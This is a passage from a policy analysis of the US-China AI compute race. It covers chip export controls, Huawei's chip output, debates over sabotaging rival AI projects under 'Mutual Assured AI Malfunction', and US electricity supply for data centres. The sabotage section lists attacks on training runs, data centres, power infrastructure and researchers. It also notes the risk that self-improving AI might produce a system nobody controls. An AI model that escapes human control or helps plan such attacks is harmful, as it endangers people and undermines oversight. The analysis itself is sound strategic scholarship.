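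Chinese remote access to chips abroad appears to be large. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian trade site's account of South China Morning Post reporting, puts it at about 1 million H100e in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is more than Huawei's entire output for the year. This remote access also means that much of the electricity behind Chinese AI comes from other countries' grids, which weakens the argument that China's own power supply will put it ahead.

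BIS (2026) announced a rule, written by the Treasury and the National Security Council, against using foreign data centres to get round US limits on chip exports. Since 19 November 2026, anyone supplying advanced American chips has needed a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China.

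The threshold is low, equivalent to about 760 H100s. Morrison Foerster gives it as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 does 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it counts as about 15,800 units. Several data centres that share work over a network count as one. Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

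The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exemption for many American-owned buyers. A few days later, the Commerce Department put trade restrictions on Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American AI compute to Chinese customers, and on six other firms in Southeast Asia. Rhodium Group cites reports that the department had earlier paused its Megaspeed investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS. The new rule's effect will depend on whether officials enforce it more consistently.

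Rhodium Group estimates that strict enforcement against rentals and smuggling, together with an end to H200 licences, would widen the American lead in compute in 2027 from six times to twelve. If American compute stays roughly the same, this implies that about half of the compute Chinese companies would otherwise have that year depends on American decisions about chips.

### Matching Colossus 2 with Chinese chips

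Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest for AI and offers a test of whether extra electricity can substitute for better chips. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses Huawei's chip sales and satellite images of the site's cooling equipment to estimate that it is running about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs. Together these provide as much compute as about 81,000 Nvidia H100s, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 has about 14 times as much, equivalent to 1.13 million H100s.

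Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the site's operating IT power at 170 MW. The power and chips that Huawei would need to match Colossus 2 at the same efficiency follow from these figures:

power per H100e = 170 MW ÷ 81,000 ≈ 2.1 kW

power needed = 1.13 million × 2.1 kW ≈ 2.4 GW

chips needed = 1.13 million ÷ 0.76 ≈ 1.5 million Ascend 910Cs

Colossus 2 does the same amount of computation on 0.95 GW, so the Chinese version would need about two and a half times as much electricity. With cooling, the Chinese site would draw up to 3.3 GW, which China could easily supply. Even if all of it came from solar panels, and nights and clouds meant installing four or five times that capacity, as Musk estimates, the site would need 13–17 GW of panels, or 2–3% of the generating capacity China added in 2025.

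The chips are a much bigger problem. By the end of March 2026, Huawei had sold 907,000 Ascend 910Cs in total, about 60% of the number needed. Gathered in one place, they would have provided about 690,000 H100e, the same as New Carlisle had that month. Huawei may never make enough 910Cs to match Colossus 2, because even if it made all 430,000 of its 2026 units after March, the total would be just over 1.3 million.

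The wide interval around Horinger's compute doesn't change this, because the number of chips needed depends only on the size of Colossus 2 and the performance of a 910C. It does affect the power estimate: matching Colossus 2 would take 5.3 GW if Horinger's 170 MW supported 36,000 H100e, and 1.4 GW if it supported 141,000. China adds enough capacity for either in a few weeks at most.

By the same calculation, Huawei's entire 2026 production of 880,000 H100e would need less than 2 GW of IT power, at 2.1 kilowatts each. China's surplus electricity can therefore make up for the inefficiency of Huawei's chips at a modest cost, but not for the shortage of them. This is strong evidence against the claim that power gives China an advantage today, though nearly all the inputs come from Epoch AI and rely on its methods.

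### Newer chips and larger systems

The calculation uses the 910C, but Huawei has already moved on to the Ascend 950, which would make Colossus 2 harder to match. The new chip has smaller logic dies than the 910C, probably because SMIC would have to discard too many large ones, and it provides only about 0.5 H100e. Huawei would need 2.2 million of them, more than all the AI chips it will make in 2026.

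Epoch expects a new building with space for 100,000 Ascend 950s to open at Horinger in early 2028. The site would then have 141,000 H100e on 351 MW, and its power per H100e would rise from 2.1 kilowatts now to 2.5.

The 950 looks better on other measures. It can do 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic, which the 910C can't do natively or doesn't advertise. The 950DT also has about half the memory bandwidth of a B300, and at Epoch's assumed prices of $20,000 for the 950DT and $40,000 for the B300, the two offer about the same bandwidth per dollar. Bandwidth matters most when a model is generating answers, so Huawei's chips may be a fairly good choice for serving users even though they are a poor one for training.

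Huawei also compensates for slower chips by linking far more of them into one tightly connected system, as in the 384-chip CloudMatrix. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* called this approach "arguably a generation ahead" of Nvidia's products at the time, because having five times as many chips as Nvidia's rack more than made up for each one being a third as fast. Huawei plans to ship 8,192-chip systems at the end of 2026 and aims to have a 15,488-chip version by late 2027. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, puts the larger system at 120 exaflops, or 120 × 10¹⁸ operations a second.

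Larger systems help developers use their chips well but don't give them more chips. An 8,192-chip system of Ascend 950s has about 4,100 H100e, so matching Colossus 2 would take around 270 such systems. The chips are also less well connected than the systems' size suggests. Every chip in Nvidia's rack can send data to any other at full speed, but in Huawei's largest systems, data going between distant chips passes through shared connections that can get congested. Performance therefore depends on how well the software keeps heavy traffic local. Huawei hasn't published measurements of how well this works. According to Shilov's headline, it has also put off selling these systems abroad because it can't meet demand at home.

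Domestic clusters are a better argument for China. The cluster of 100,000 Chinese chips in Zhengzhou, called Sugon 8000, had been running for more than a month by late August 2026. Li reports that it could handle 5–10% of China's demand for AI output if it did nothing else. If its chips were as good as the 910C, it would have 76,000 H100e, and the formula from the one-gigawatt example gives its capacity for training over 100 days:

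100,000 × 0.76 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 million ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁶ operations

That is more than the roughly 10²⁶ that a recent frontier training run took. Even if immature software halved the result, the cluster could in principle train a frontier-scale model in a hundred days. The chip shortage therefore doesn't stop China from doing one very large run. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues more generally that export controls affect a whole ecosystem more than any single training run. A country with fewer chips can still train a good model, but it has fewer left for experiments, serving users and training the next model.

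Such a run has been difficult on Chinese chips. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, but went back to Nvidia after failing to complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site. Huawei's software should improve as more developers use it and find faults for Huawei to fix. Export controls speed this up by leaving Chinese companies with fewer alternatives, though they still choose Nvidia chips when they can get them.

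Brookings objects instead that China may not be competing mainly on compute. It says Chinese policymakers care more about efficient models and getting businesses to use AI than about reaching the most advanced systems first. This may be true, but it doesn't support the argument that electricity will put China ahead, because running AI across a whole economy also takes many chips.

### Why the limit could loosen around 2030

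The case for chips is weaker for 2030 than for 2026. Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, argues that export controls can delay China but can't secure lasting American leadership. Epoch's own forecasts allow for this possibility. In its most optimistic scenario for China, the country's production of HBM wafers grows 18-fold between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030, and Huawei makes 12–18 million H100e in 2030, at least 13 times its 2026 output.

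Huawei also hopes to work around its lithography problem by stacking logic dies vertically, a technique it calls LogicFolding. By 2031 it aims to match the transistor density of a 1.4-nanometre process, far beyond what SMIC can print in a single layer. Huawei is starting with phone chips because small dies are much easier to stack. Epoch AI calculates that if 70% of phone-sized dies had no defects, only 12% of dies the size of the largest AI chips would have none. About half of two-die stacks would then work for phones, but only around 1% would for AI chips. The first Ascend to use the technique is due in 2030, two years after Nvidia plans to stack denser dies of its own.

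Hart reports that China's official target for 2030 is 9,800 exaflops of AI computing capacity. If the government is counting 16-bit operations, that is about 10 million H100e for the whole country, less than half of what Nvidia is making in 2026.

In all of Rhodium's scenarios for 2030, the United States stays ahead of China, but the size of its lead depends heavily on how fast Chinese chip production grows. With strict controls, the lead is 17 to 1 if production grows slowly and 5 to 1 if it grows quickly. With looser controls and rapid growth, the lead falls to 3 to 1.

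Electricity would also matter more if Huawei reached Epoch's optimistic figure. At Horinger's efficiency, 12–18 million H100e would draw 25–38 GW, although newer chips should need less. Few countries could connect that much in a year, but China probably could. Nvidia's customers would have a similar problem, because Nvidia's 2028 output of nearly 100 million H100e would draw roughly 45 GW even at the efficiency projected for Meta's Hyperion site. But Huawei's best case for 2030 would exceed what they could run only if more than four-fifths of those chips had no power.

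## The view that large clusters invite sabotage, so no lead is safe

The arguments about electricity and chips both assume that the country with the biggest clusters will be able to use them without interference. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang doubt this. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. In their March 2025 paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, they argued that rivals would sabotage any project that seemed about to give one country control of the most powerful AI, and that the expectation of sabotage could stop countries from trying. They called this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War standoff in which either superpower would have brought about its own ruin by attacking the other.

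### Why a state might attack before the lead is decisive

The argument is about superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly every mental task. A country that had it alone could put vast numbers of superhuman scientists and engineers to work on weapons. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics of the original paper, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) suggest that the results could undermine nuclear deterrence, for example through much better missile defences. A rival would then depend on the leader's goodwill. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that American promises of peaceful use would reassure Russia.

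Hendrycks and his co-authors think a government that waits until it is sure of the danger could act too late, because of what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research without human help. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has speculated about doing a decade's worth of research in a year. At that speed, a country that automated its research six months before its rival would do five years' worth of ordinary research in that time. Six months is also roughly Huang's estimate of the American lead. A lead that looks harmless today could therefore become decisive soon after the recursion starts, so the rival's best chance to act is before it starts or very early on.

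Rivals would also have reason to fear a project that failed, because AI systems designing their own successors, with few people checking the work, might produce something that nobody controls. This would threaten every country, including the leader's allies.

On this view, the gigawatt campuses that count as a strength in the argument about electricity also create an opportunity for sabotage. Frontier training needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings that are too big and too hot to put underground easily. Hendrycks and Khoja add that most AI companies have lax security, and that a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Fixing these weaknesses would take time and money that the leader would rather spend on staying ahead.

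### What the threat requires and how it would escalate

The threat of sabotage works only if rivals can observe a project, disrupt it, and convince its owner that they would. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of superintelligence, divides these requirements into seven. There must be a line that a dangerous project can't avoid crossing, and rivals must be able to monitor it and say clearly where it is. They need the means and the will to attack. The likely loss must outweigh the potential gain, and the threatened government must respond to costs and benefits.

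The original paper arranges the possible attacks as an escalation ladder:

1. Covert sabotage, such as interfering with a training run so that the model comes out worse.
2. Open cyberattacks.
3. Physical attacks on data centres or on the power plants that supply them.
4. Wider hostilities that threaten things unrelated to AI.

Starting with small measures gives the other side a chance to back down and lets the attacker find out whether those measures are enough. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review of the debate by Delaney, a researcher at the think tank IAPS, lists more severe options. An attacker could hire local criminals to cut fibre-optic cables or damage grid connections, assassinate leading researchers or, at the extreme, explode nuclear weapons high in the atmosphere to burn out electronics across the continental United States.

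Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to explain the escalation ladder to one another in advance and to discuss which kinds of project would provoke escalation. They also want transparency about what data centres are doing, eventually through inspections, some of them AI-assisted. They propose building AI data centres far from cities. Delaney explains that an attack would then kill fewer people and be less likely to start a larger war. China's programme of moving training to its western regions is already consistent with this proposal, though its aim is cheap power.

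The plan oddly requires each side to leave its own projects exposed. Hendrycks and Khoja advise against protecting AI development in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. Delaney extends this reasoning and suggests that anyone who wants MAIM should oppose the highest grade of cybersecurity for AI companies, so that rivals can look inside and don't have to resort to missiles. Weak security would also make the models easier to steal.

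MAIM is partly a forecast and partly advice. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, Hendrycks and Schmidt said they expected it to become "the default regime". Their advice is meant to make that regime less dangerous, so someone can reject the advice and still accept the forecast.

### Where the likeness to nuclear deterrence fails

Under MAD, both sides had nuclear weapons and could see an attack coming. Both knew that enough weapons would survive a first strike to devastate the attacker, so neither attacked. Under MAIM, by contrast, a country begins a dangerous project, and a rival notices and damages it before it is complete. A country that expects this may never begin.

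| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the response | A nuclear attack | A project that seems close to dominance |
| What the response does | Devastates the attacker | Stops or slows the project |
| When it comes | After the attack | Before the project succeeds |
| What each side must protect | Its ability to strike back | Its ability to reach the other's projects |

Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that MAIM clearly lacks four of the seven features that made nuclear deterrence stable, and may lack the other three. They object, among other things, that a country may not know who attacked its data centres and may not be able to hit back. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that neither matters, because MAIM relies on pre-emption rather than retaliation. An AI company that expects sabotage has a reason to hold back even if it never learns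 who was responsible.

The reply works for retaliation but is less convincing on attribution. Hendrycks and Khoja also want the lower rungs of the ladder to communicate a rival's growing discomfort, and anonymous sabotage communicates very little. A company whose training run fails may blame its own engineers, and a government that suspects foul play may blame the wrong country.

Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM reverses the lesson of the Cold War. In his account, peace depended on neither side being able to gain from striking first, whereas MAIM requires both sides to keep the ability to strike first and to threaten to use it. Hendrycks and Khoja don't claim that MAIM works like Cold War deterrence. They hope only to delay superintelligence and the conflict around it for some years, until states can reach an agreement they can verify. They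 compare MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. But Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to answer an attack, and the United States, China and Russia all have them.

### Whether a lead would be dangerous enough

Wildeford and Delaney doubt the premise. They point out that AI has advanced in steps small enough for rivals to follow, and that China could steal a leading model by copying its weights, the file of numbers that training produces. They also think a country could protect its nuclear forces well enough to keep a deterrent even against superintelligence. Delaney's review adds that a country can keep its nuclear command systems off outside networks, and that an attack on the missiles themselves might leave dozens of warheads ready to launch.

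Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small advances, earlier in some fields than in others. Scientific discoveries need testing and new weapons need manufacturing, so there may never be a single moment when one country could impose its will on the rest.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that automated research could turn a gap of months into an overwhelming one, and that most frontier companies are planning for it. A comment defending the paper, posted under Wildeford and Delaney's article, concedes that neither side would have much reason to attack if both were confident that the gap would stay small throughout. The comment counts the theft of weights as sabotage, since it also narrows the gap. Theft would be a much less provocative way for China to deal with an American lead than bombing Indiana, although China might not have enough chips to make full use of what it stole.

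Governments may also fail to notice the danger. According to Delaney, more influential people in China than in the United States doubt that today's kind of language model can lead to superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja think intelligence agencies will recognise the danger, since their job includes spying on rivals' technology and preparing to disrupt it even when the stakes are low. They seem right about the spying, but having a contingency plan for a cyberattack does not mean a head of government will order one.

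### Knowing when to act

AI development has no event as hard to mistake as a missile attack. Hendrycks proposes a red line at the recursion, in which thousands of AI systems do AI research with no people involved. MIRI calls this about the last point at which anyone could react. Developers can also approach it gradually, because each new model speeds up its makers' research a little more than the one before. This allows "salami slicing", or taking steps so small that none seems worth a war.

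Moving the line back to models that could automate research doesn't help much. A model that is better at general programming is usually better at AI research too, so the line would cover a lot of ordinary development. Developers can't reliably predict what their next model will do, and they can extend a finished model's abilities with further training and better tools. A foreign government would have to judge all this from outside.

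Hendrycks and Khoja respond that a red line can work without being exact. Courts enforce laws that depend on words like "reasonable", and the United States has deterred cyberattacks on its power grid without saying precisely what would provoke it. Similarly, Delaney notes that NATO countries haven't specified what a Russian jet must do before they shoot it down, yet Russia is more careful than it would be if they never shot any down. Hendrycks and Khoja also say that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, long enough to respond.

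The Russian jet is a weaker precedent than it looks, because both sides can track a jet. In AI, the line would be vague and the conduct would also be partly hidden. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) makes the difficulty of observing rivals its main objection to MAIM, though how much outsiders can learn about a data centre is an empirical question. Hendrycks and his co-authors would use the threat of sabotage to get inspections. MIRI objects that this is circular, since a state needs to know what its rival is doing before it can credibly threaten to attack over it.

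States could tie their threats to things that are easier to observe. The comment under Wildeford and Delaney's article suggests that a state could threaten to attack any large underground data centre under construction. MIRI would draw the line at advanced chip factories or at the concentration of compute needed for frontier AI, which would mean preventing advanced AI and giving up some of its benefits. Building a giant cluster would then cross the line, whatever its owner did with it. A limit of 1 GW of IT power would come too late, because New Carlisle has already passed it.

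Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) worried most about states acting on bad information. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary published soon after the original paper, they foresaw governments watching each other with near-paranoia and a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja say that this is an objection to the race to superintelligence, and that poor visibility would tempt states to attack even if nobody had thought of MAIM. They have a point, since intelligence agencies can become alarmed without a published doctrine. But a government that has publicly promised to attack under certain conditions loses face if it hesitates, and could feel pushed to act on evidence it would otherwise have thought too thin.

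### Whether a rival would dare

The United States said in its 2018 nuclear posture review that it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja cite this threat as evidence that a vague warning can deter, while Wildeford and Delaney see it as a reason for China to leave American data centres alone. If Washington counts large AI clusters as critical infrastructure, the example supports Wildeford and Delaney more, because the threat that has protected the power grid would protect the clusters too.

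Wildeford and Delaney suggest that the United States could build on this by protecting its sites, hiding its progress and promising massive retaliation for any attack on its AI projects. They admit this would be risky. The comment defending MAIM accepts that the strategy could work as a defence, though a destabilising one.

In Mazarr's summary of the RAND critique, neither China nor the United States could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. The number of targets an attacker would need to hit depends on its goal. The three largest AI sites of November 2026 together had about 2.8 GW of IT power, or up to 3.9 GW with cooling. Destroying them could interrupt some of the world's biggest training runs, but it would remove capacity equal to at most 13% of what AI data centres had worldwide at the end of 2025, and a smaller share of today's.

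Hendrycks and Khoja rely on gradual escalation to make the threat believable. A state that has already carried out minor sabotage has shown that it is serious, so the leading state will find its next warning harder to dismiss. Delaney finds this plausible. He notes that China has issued many "final warnings" that it did not act on, but also that most Americans would rather avoid a nuclear war than dominate the world with AI. He suspects that China would agree to restrain its AI development if the United States did the same, which would make it easier for Washington to give way.

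How other countries would judge an attack also matters. *Attacking Big Data*, from the Lieber Institute, a centre for the law of war at the US Military Academy, lists three cases in which international law permits the use of force: the other state consents, the UN Security Council authorises it, or a state is defending itself against an actual or imminent armed attack. Training a model doesn't obviously fit any of them. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a bid for total dominance can count as an act of war, and they predict that norms will change once governments understand the stakes, as happened with nuclear weapons. But for now, as Wildeford and Delaney say, governments regard training an AI model as normal business and firing missiles at a data centre as outrageous.

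### What an attack would leave behind

If a cluster is destroyed, its owners still have their researchers, their methods and any copies of the weights stored elsewhere. Developers who discover tampering in a training run can go back to an earlier saved version. MIRI notes that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games MIRI's essay describes, American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both sides carried on more slowly.

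Companies would also replace what they had lost. Suppose an attack destroyed 90% of a country's AI compute but left construction and chip deliveries alone, and suppose the total had been growing 3.3 times a year, as the record for compute at one site has. After *t* years the country would have 3.3ᵗ times its old total, minus the 0.9 that it lost, so:

time to regain the old total = log(1 + 0.9) ÷ log(3.3) ≈ 0.54 years

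A country that lost 90% of its chips would need about six and a half months to return to its old total, and one that lost 50% would need about four. The delay shrinks as new chips come to outnumber the lost ones. After a 90% loss, the country would reach 3.3 times its old total less than three months later than it would have without the attack.

These figures make the defender's position look better than it would be. Investors and builders would be unlikely to carry on as usual during a series of attacks, and a developer with plenty of new chips would still need somewhere with enough electricity to run them. Stopping the chip factories too would matter even more, because the loss would then last until they reopened. But a Chinese attack on TSMC would also cut off many of the foreign chips that Chinese companies use.

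The RAND authors also argued from delay that if giving up a project would leave a country about as badly off as losing it to sabotage, the country may as well carry on and hope. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM is useful even against a rival that won't give up. The rival would have to spend money on defences, might choose less alarming research methods, and would reveal its intentions by refusing to negotiate. Spending on defences slows a project, but a leader that has finished protecting its clusters is harder to stop than before.

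Critics usually judge sabotage by whether it could prevent superintelligence, and a six-month delay is very little by that standard. But it matters a lot to a country that trails by about six months. The claim that no lead is safe therefore requires sabotage to achieve much less than MAIM does, since an attack could erase much of a lead without stopping anyone permanently. The attacker would still have to avoid similar retaliation. If the United States responded by destroying an equal share of China's compute, the US advantage of seven or nine to one would be unchanged.

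Delaney roughly estimates a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If so, he gives China's attacks a 60% chance of delaying American AI by at least six months, and if they do, a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying all three gives about a 25% chance that MAIM correctly predicts what will happen. Multiplying the first two gives 42%, which is closer to the chance that sabotage would seriously damage an American lead if the United States pressed on. These are one researcher's guesses, and he had earlier co-written an article saying that mutual sabotage probably wouldn't work.

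### Protecting the clusters instead

RAND's later proposals reverse MAIM's advice. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise formally not to attack each other's AI projects. Since neither would trust the other's promise, he would back the promises with better intelligence, continued investment in AI, and data centres that are dispersed, hidden and well defended. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also argue for making the AI industry more resilient, without trying to win the race or slow it down. Mueller and Mazarr both worked on the original RAND critique, so these proposals aren't independent of it.

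Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a secretive, heavily protected race would cause panic and uncontrolled escalation. In RAND's view, a well-defended data centre removes a rival's temptation to strike first, whereas under MAIM it suggests to the rival that the owner is preparing to pull far ahead and that the time to stop it is running out. Judging whether a data centre can be protected at all requires evidence about attacks and about splitting training between distant sites.

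### Data centres as instruments of national power

In *AI Sovereignty*, Clancy and Naugle (2026) think data centres could become military targets even if no one is close to superintelligence. Clancy works at a University of Maryland laboratory for intelligence and security, and Naugle at Sandia National Laboratories. They compare AI to air power, with models as generations of aircraft and data centres as the airfields, which an enemy can find and hit. They would measure a country's power in AI by its total computing capacity and number of frontier models, and its sovereignty by how much of these it controls itself. Many of the risks they discuss were hypothetical when they began the paper in January 2026, but by the time they finished, Iran had deliberately struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates.

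In this model, a country's AI capability grows through investment in chips, electricity, water, data and skilled workers, and a shortage of any one can hold back the rest. An adversary can try to create such a shortage with drones or cyberattacks, but also with diplomacy, economic pressure, or propaganda that stirs up local opposition to data centres and the power projects that serve them.

The model is qualitative. Its diagrams use arrows to show which factors raise or lower others, and its curves of growth over time are hypotheses. Clancy and Naugle leave simulation to future work, so they can't say how large any of these effects would be. The paper also isn't evidence that AI will become an instrument of national power, because they assume this from the start.

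This view does highlight how long each input takes to replace. Nvidia makes millions of AI chips a year, while a large gas turbine can take six years to arrive. At a site with its own power plant, an attack on the turbines might therefore do more lasting damage than an attack on the chips.

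## How fast the United States can supply power to new data centres

The case for a Chinese lead in AI depends on American developers waiting a long time for electricity. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* (2025), from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls electricity supply the "most acutely binding constraint" on American computing capacity. In December 2025, Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America’s AI power problem?* argued that shortages would add "months — but not years" to construction. Both claims could be true, since the tightest constraint on a project may still delay it by only a few months. The main disagreement is over how easily developers can get power without waiting for the grid.

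### Why a grid connection takes years

CSIS measures how quickly data centres can get electricity by "speed-to-power", the time from choosing a site to having power there. In Northern Virginia, the world's largest data-centre market, the wait for power can be seven years.

A developer first asks the local utility for a connection, and engineers study whether the grid could carry the extra load. A backlog of these studies has built up, partly because companies file speculative or duplicate requests. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), reports that two-thirds of requests disappear when developers have to pay for them.

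If the local network is too weak, the utility has to strengthen it. New lines need permits and the consent of landowners, who numbered 1,700 in one case that Epoch AI mentions. The United States built about 700 miles of transmission line a year from 2017 to 2021, down from 2,000 a year in the previous five years. The site also needs large transformers to lower the voltage. Manufacturers make these to order. The average wait in North America has grown from one year before the pandemic to more than two years, and some buyers wait five.

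The region must also have enough power stations to meet peak demand. American generating capacity grew by 172 GW between 2010 and 2024, but CSIS found that the capacity that grid operators can rely on had stagnated, because wind and solar farms replaced coal plants. PJM, the largest American grid operator, counts a coal plant at 84% of its rated capacity and a solar farm at 13%. CSIS concludes that the country has effectively no spare capacity, so each new gigawatt of data centres needs a new gigawatt of reliable supply in the same region.

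New power stations must queue too, and in 2024 the median project waited 30 months for approval and another 35 to start operating. Many projects never start operating. *US Grid Constraints*, by Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026) for SemiAnalysis, found that since 2020 developers in PJM's area had dropped about 24 GW of projects that already had signed connection agreements, mostly because of problems with permits, late equipment or financing. PJM's auction for 2027–28 left it about 6.5 GW short of its target.

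Utilities also miss the dates they give. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues describe a typical case in which a utility offers 500 MW for 2027 and later postpones it to 2029, usually without paying a penalty. In August 2026, OpenAI had to delay a $20 billion data centre near the Georgia coast after a problem with the utility (Skibell 2026, *OpenAI forced to delay plans for $20B data center in Georgia*).

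Local opposition is also growing. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map* (2026) cites a March Gallup survey in which 71% of American adults opposed building AI data centres in their area. Candidates who favoured restrictions did well in the November elections, and OpenAI then discussed revising the capacity it expects for 2027, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges to cover power costs at future US computing campuses* (2026) reports that the company also promised to pay all power and related infrastructure costs for future campuses it owns. The promise might reduce opposition over electricity bills, but it won't address objections to noise, land use or AI itself.

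### Where 100 GW could come from

Epoch AI expected American AI data centres to need 30–80 GW by 2030. To be safe, it tested its argument against a demand of 100 GW, about four times California's average consumption. It looked at three main ways to supply that much power.

Gas was the largest source. GE Vernova and Siemens, two of the three biggest turbine makers, plan to build more than 200 GW of turbines by 2030. Most of these will probably go abroad, because American customers provide only about 40% of GE Vernova's revenue and 20% of Siemens'. At those shares, roughly 70 GW would stay in the United States. Grid planners expect about 80% of a gas plant's capacity to be available at peak demand, which leaves around 55 GW for all users, including AI data centres.

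For solar, Epoch assumed that the country would keep installing 40 GW a year. It divided the five-year total of 200 GW by five to allow for nights and clouds, which gave 40 GW. Using PJM's 13% rating instead would give 26 GW.

Together, gas and solar would add about 80–95 GW of reliable supply. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, who track 40,000 generating units, reach a similar total using a different method. They expect the grid to gain about 15 GW of reliable capacity a year now, rising to more than 20 GW a year by the end of the decade, for a total of around 85 GW over five years. Factories and other users will take some of that, so new plants on the grid can't supply 100 GW of AI data centres by themselves.

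Demand may also be much higher than Epoch assumed. SemiAnalysis expects the United States to add 21 GW of data centres of all kinds in 2026 and 84 GW in 2030. If annual additions grow steadily between those years, they would total more than 250 GW from 2026 to 2030. Epoch mentioned a forecast of that size in a footnote but was sceptical of it.

The remaining option, demand response, needs no new power stations. Utilities build grids to meet demand in the few peak hours each year, so the grids usually have spare capacity. A data centre that agrees to draw less power in peak hours can use that capacity the rest of the time. Epoch cites an estimate that American grids could take on 76 GW of new data centres if these cut their annual electricity use by 0.25%. That equals 22 hours of complete shutdown, but the estimate spreads the reduction over about 85 hours, in which a site would cut its load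 by a quarter on average. A 1% cut would make room for 126 GW. CSIS's statement that there is no spare capacity concerns the peak hours, so it doesn't contradict these figures.

Progress on demand response was slow in 2026. Google already had agreements in Indiana and Tennessee, and in July Texas adopted rules that let a data centre connect at full size if the grid operator can reduce its power use when lines are congested. Technology companies strongly opposed PJM's proposal. SemiAnalysis thinks flexibility could make tens of gigawatts available but is cautious about the next few years because of commercial and regulatory obstacles. Epoch warned that nobody knows what happens when data centres try this at close to 100 GW. The 76 GW is therefore a fair estimate of the technical potential, but it should not be used as a forecast for 2030.

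### Whether money can shorten the wait

Epoch AI expected companies to find the power anyway because they can afford to pay high prices for it. The chips in a frontier data centre cost about ten times as much as the power, so power would still cost less than a third as much as the chips if its price tripled. The earlier figures for an H100 cluster give a similar ratio.

The Carnegie paper supports this with a financial model of a 100 MW data centre worth about $10 billion over its life. In this model, opening a year late reduces that value by $543 million, while doubling the price of electricity for the life of the site reduces it by $441 million. A developer would therefore do better to pay twice the price for power than to wait an extra year for it.

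Oracle's 2.45 GW campus in New Mexico, part of OpenAI's Stargate programme, is waiting for a 17-mile gas pipeline. The pipeline will supply fuel cells, which turn gas into electricity without burning it. State regulators have refused it twice, and its completion date has slipped from August 2026 to February 2027, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Oracle's 2.45 GW Data Center Is Waiting on a 17-Mile Pipeline* (2026). Oracle is considering trucking in gas at four times the price, as it already does near Salt Lake City. In September it sent the site's developer a force majeure notice, which claims that events beyond a party's control have disrupted a contract, according to Wheatley's *Oracle issues 'force majeure' notice to developer of New Mexico data center* (2026).

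Epoch was right that companies would pay almost anything for power. In Carnegie's model, doubling the price of gas adds only $20 million to the lifetime cost of a 100 MW site, so trucking gas in for a few months is well worth it. But Oracle had the money and still did not get the pipeline approved, and supplying a 2.45 GW campus by truck would be a much bigger job than supplying an ordinary data centre.

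### Power plants at the data centre

Developers have mostly responded to slow grid connections by generating power on site. In June 2026 SemiAnalysis forecast that on-site plants would power well over half of the new American data centres opening from 2028. It expected these plants to start up around 2027–28, while many grid connections were being delayed towards 2030.

Large turbines have been harder to get than Epoch's production figures suggest. SemiAnalysis reported waits of three to four years, up from about 18 months historically, and expected the grid to gain less than 10 GW of gas plants a year in 2026 and 2027. Developers got round the shortage by buying smaller turbines, piston engines and fuel cells from companies such as Bloom Energy, Bergen Engines and Wärtsilä. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues say this proved "far easier than many had feared".

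AI companies have also become less demanding about reliability. Traditional data centres are designed to lose power for only a few minutes a year, and guaranteeing that with a private power plant is expensive. Many of Meta's new AI sites are designed to run 99% of the time and have no backup generators. They could be down for more than three days a year, but a training run can restart from its last saved version.

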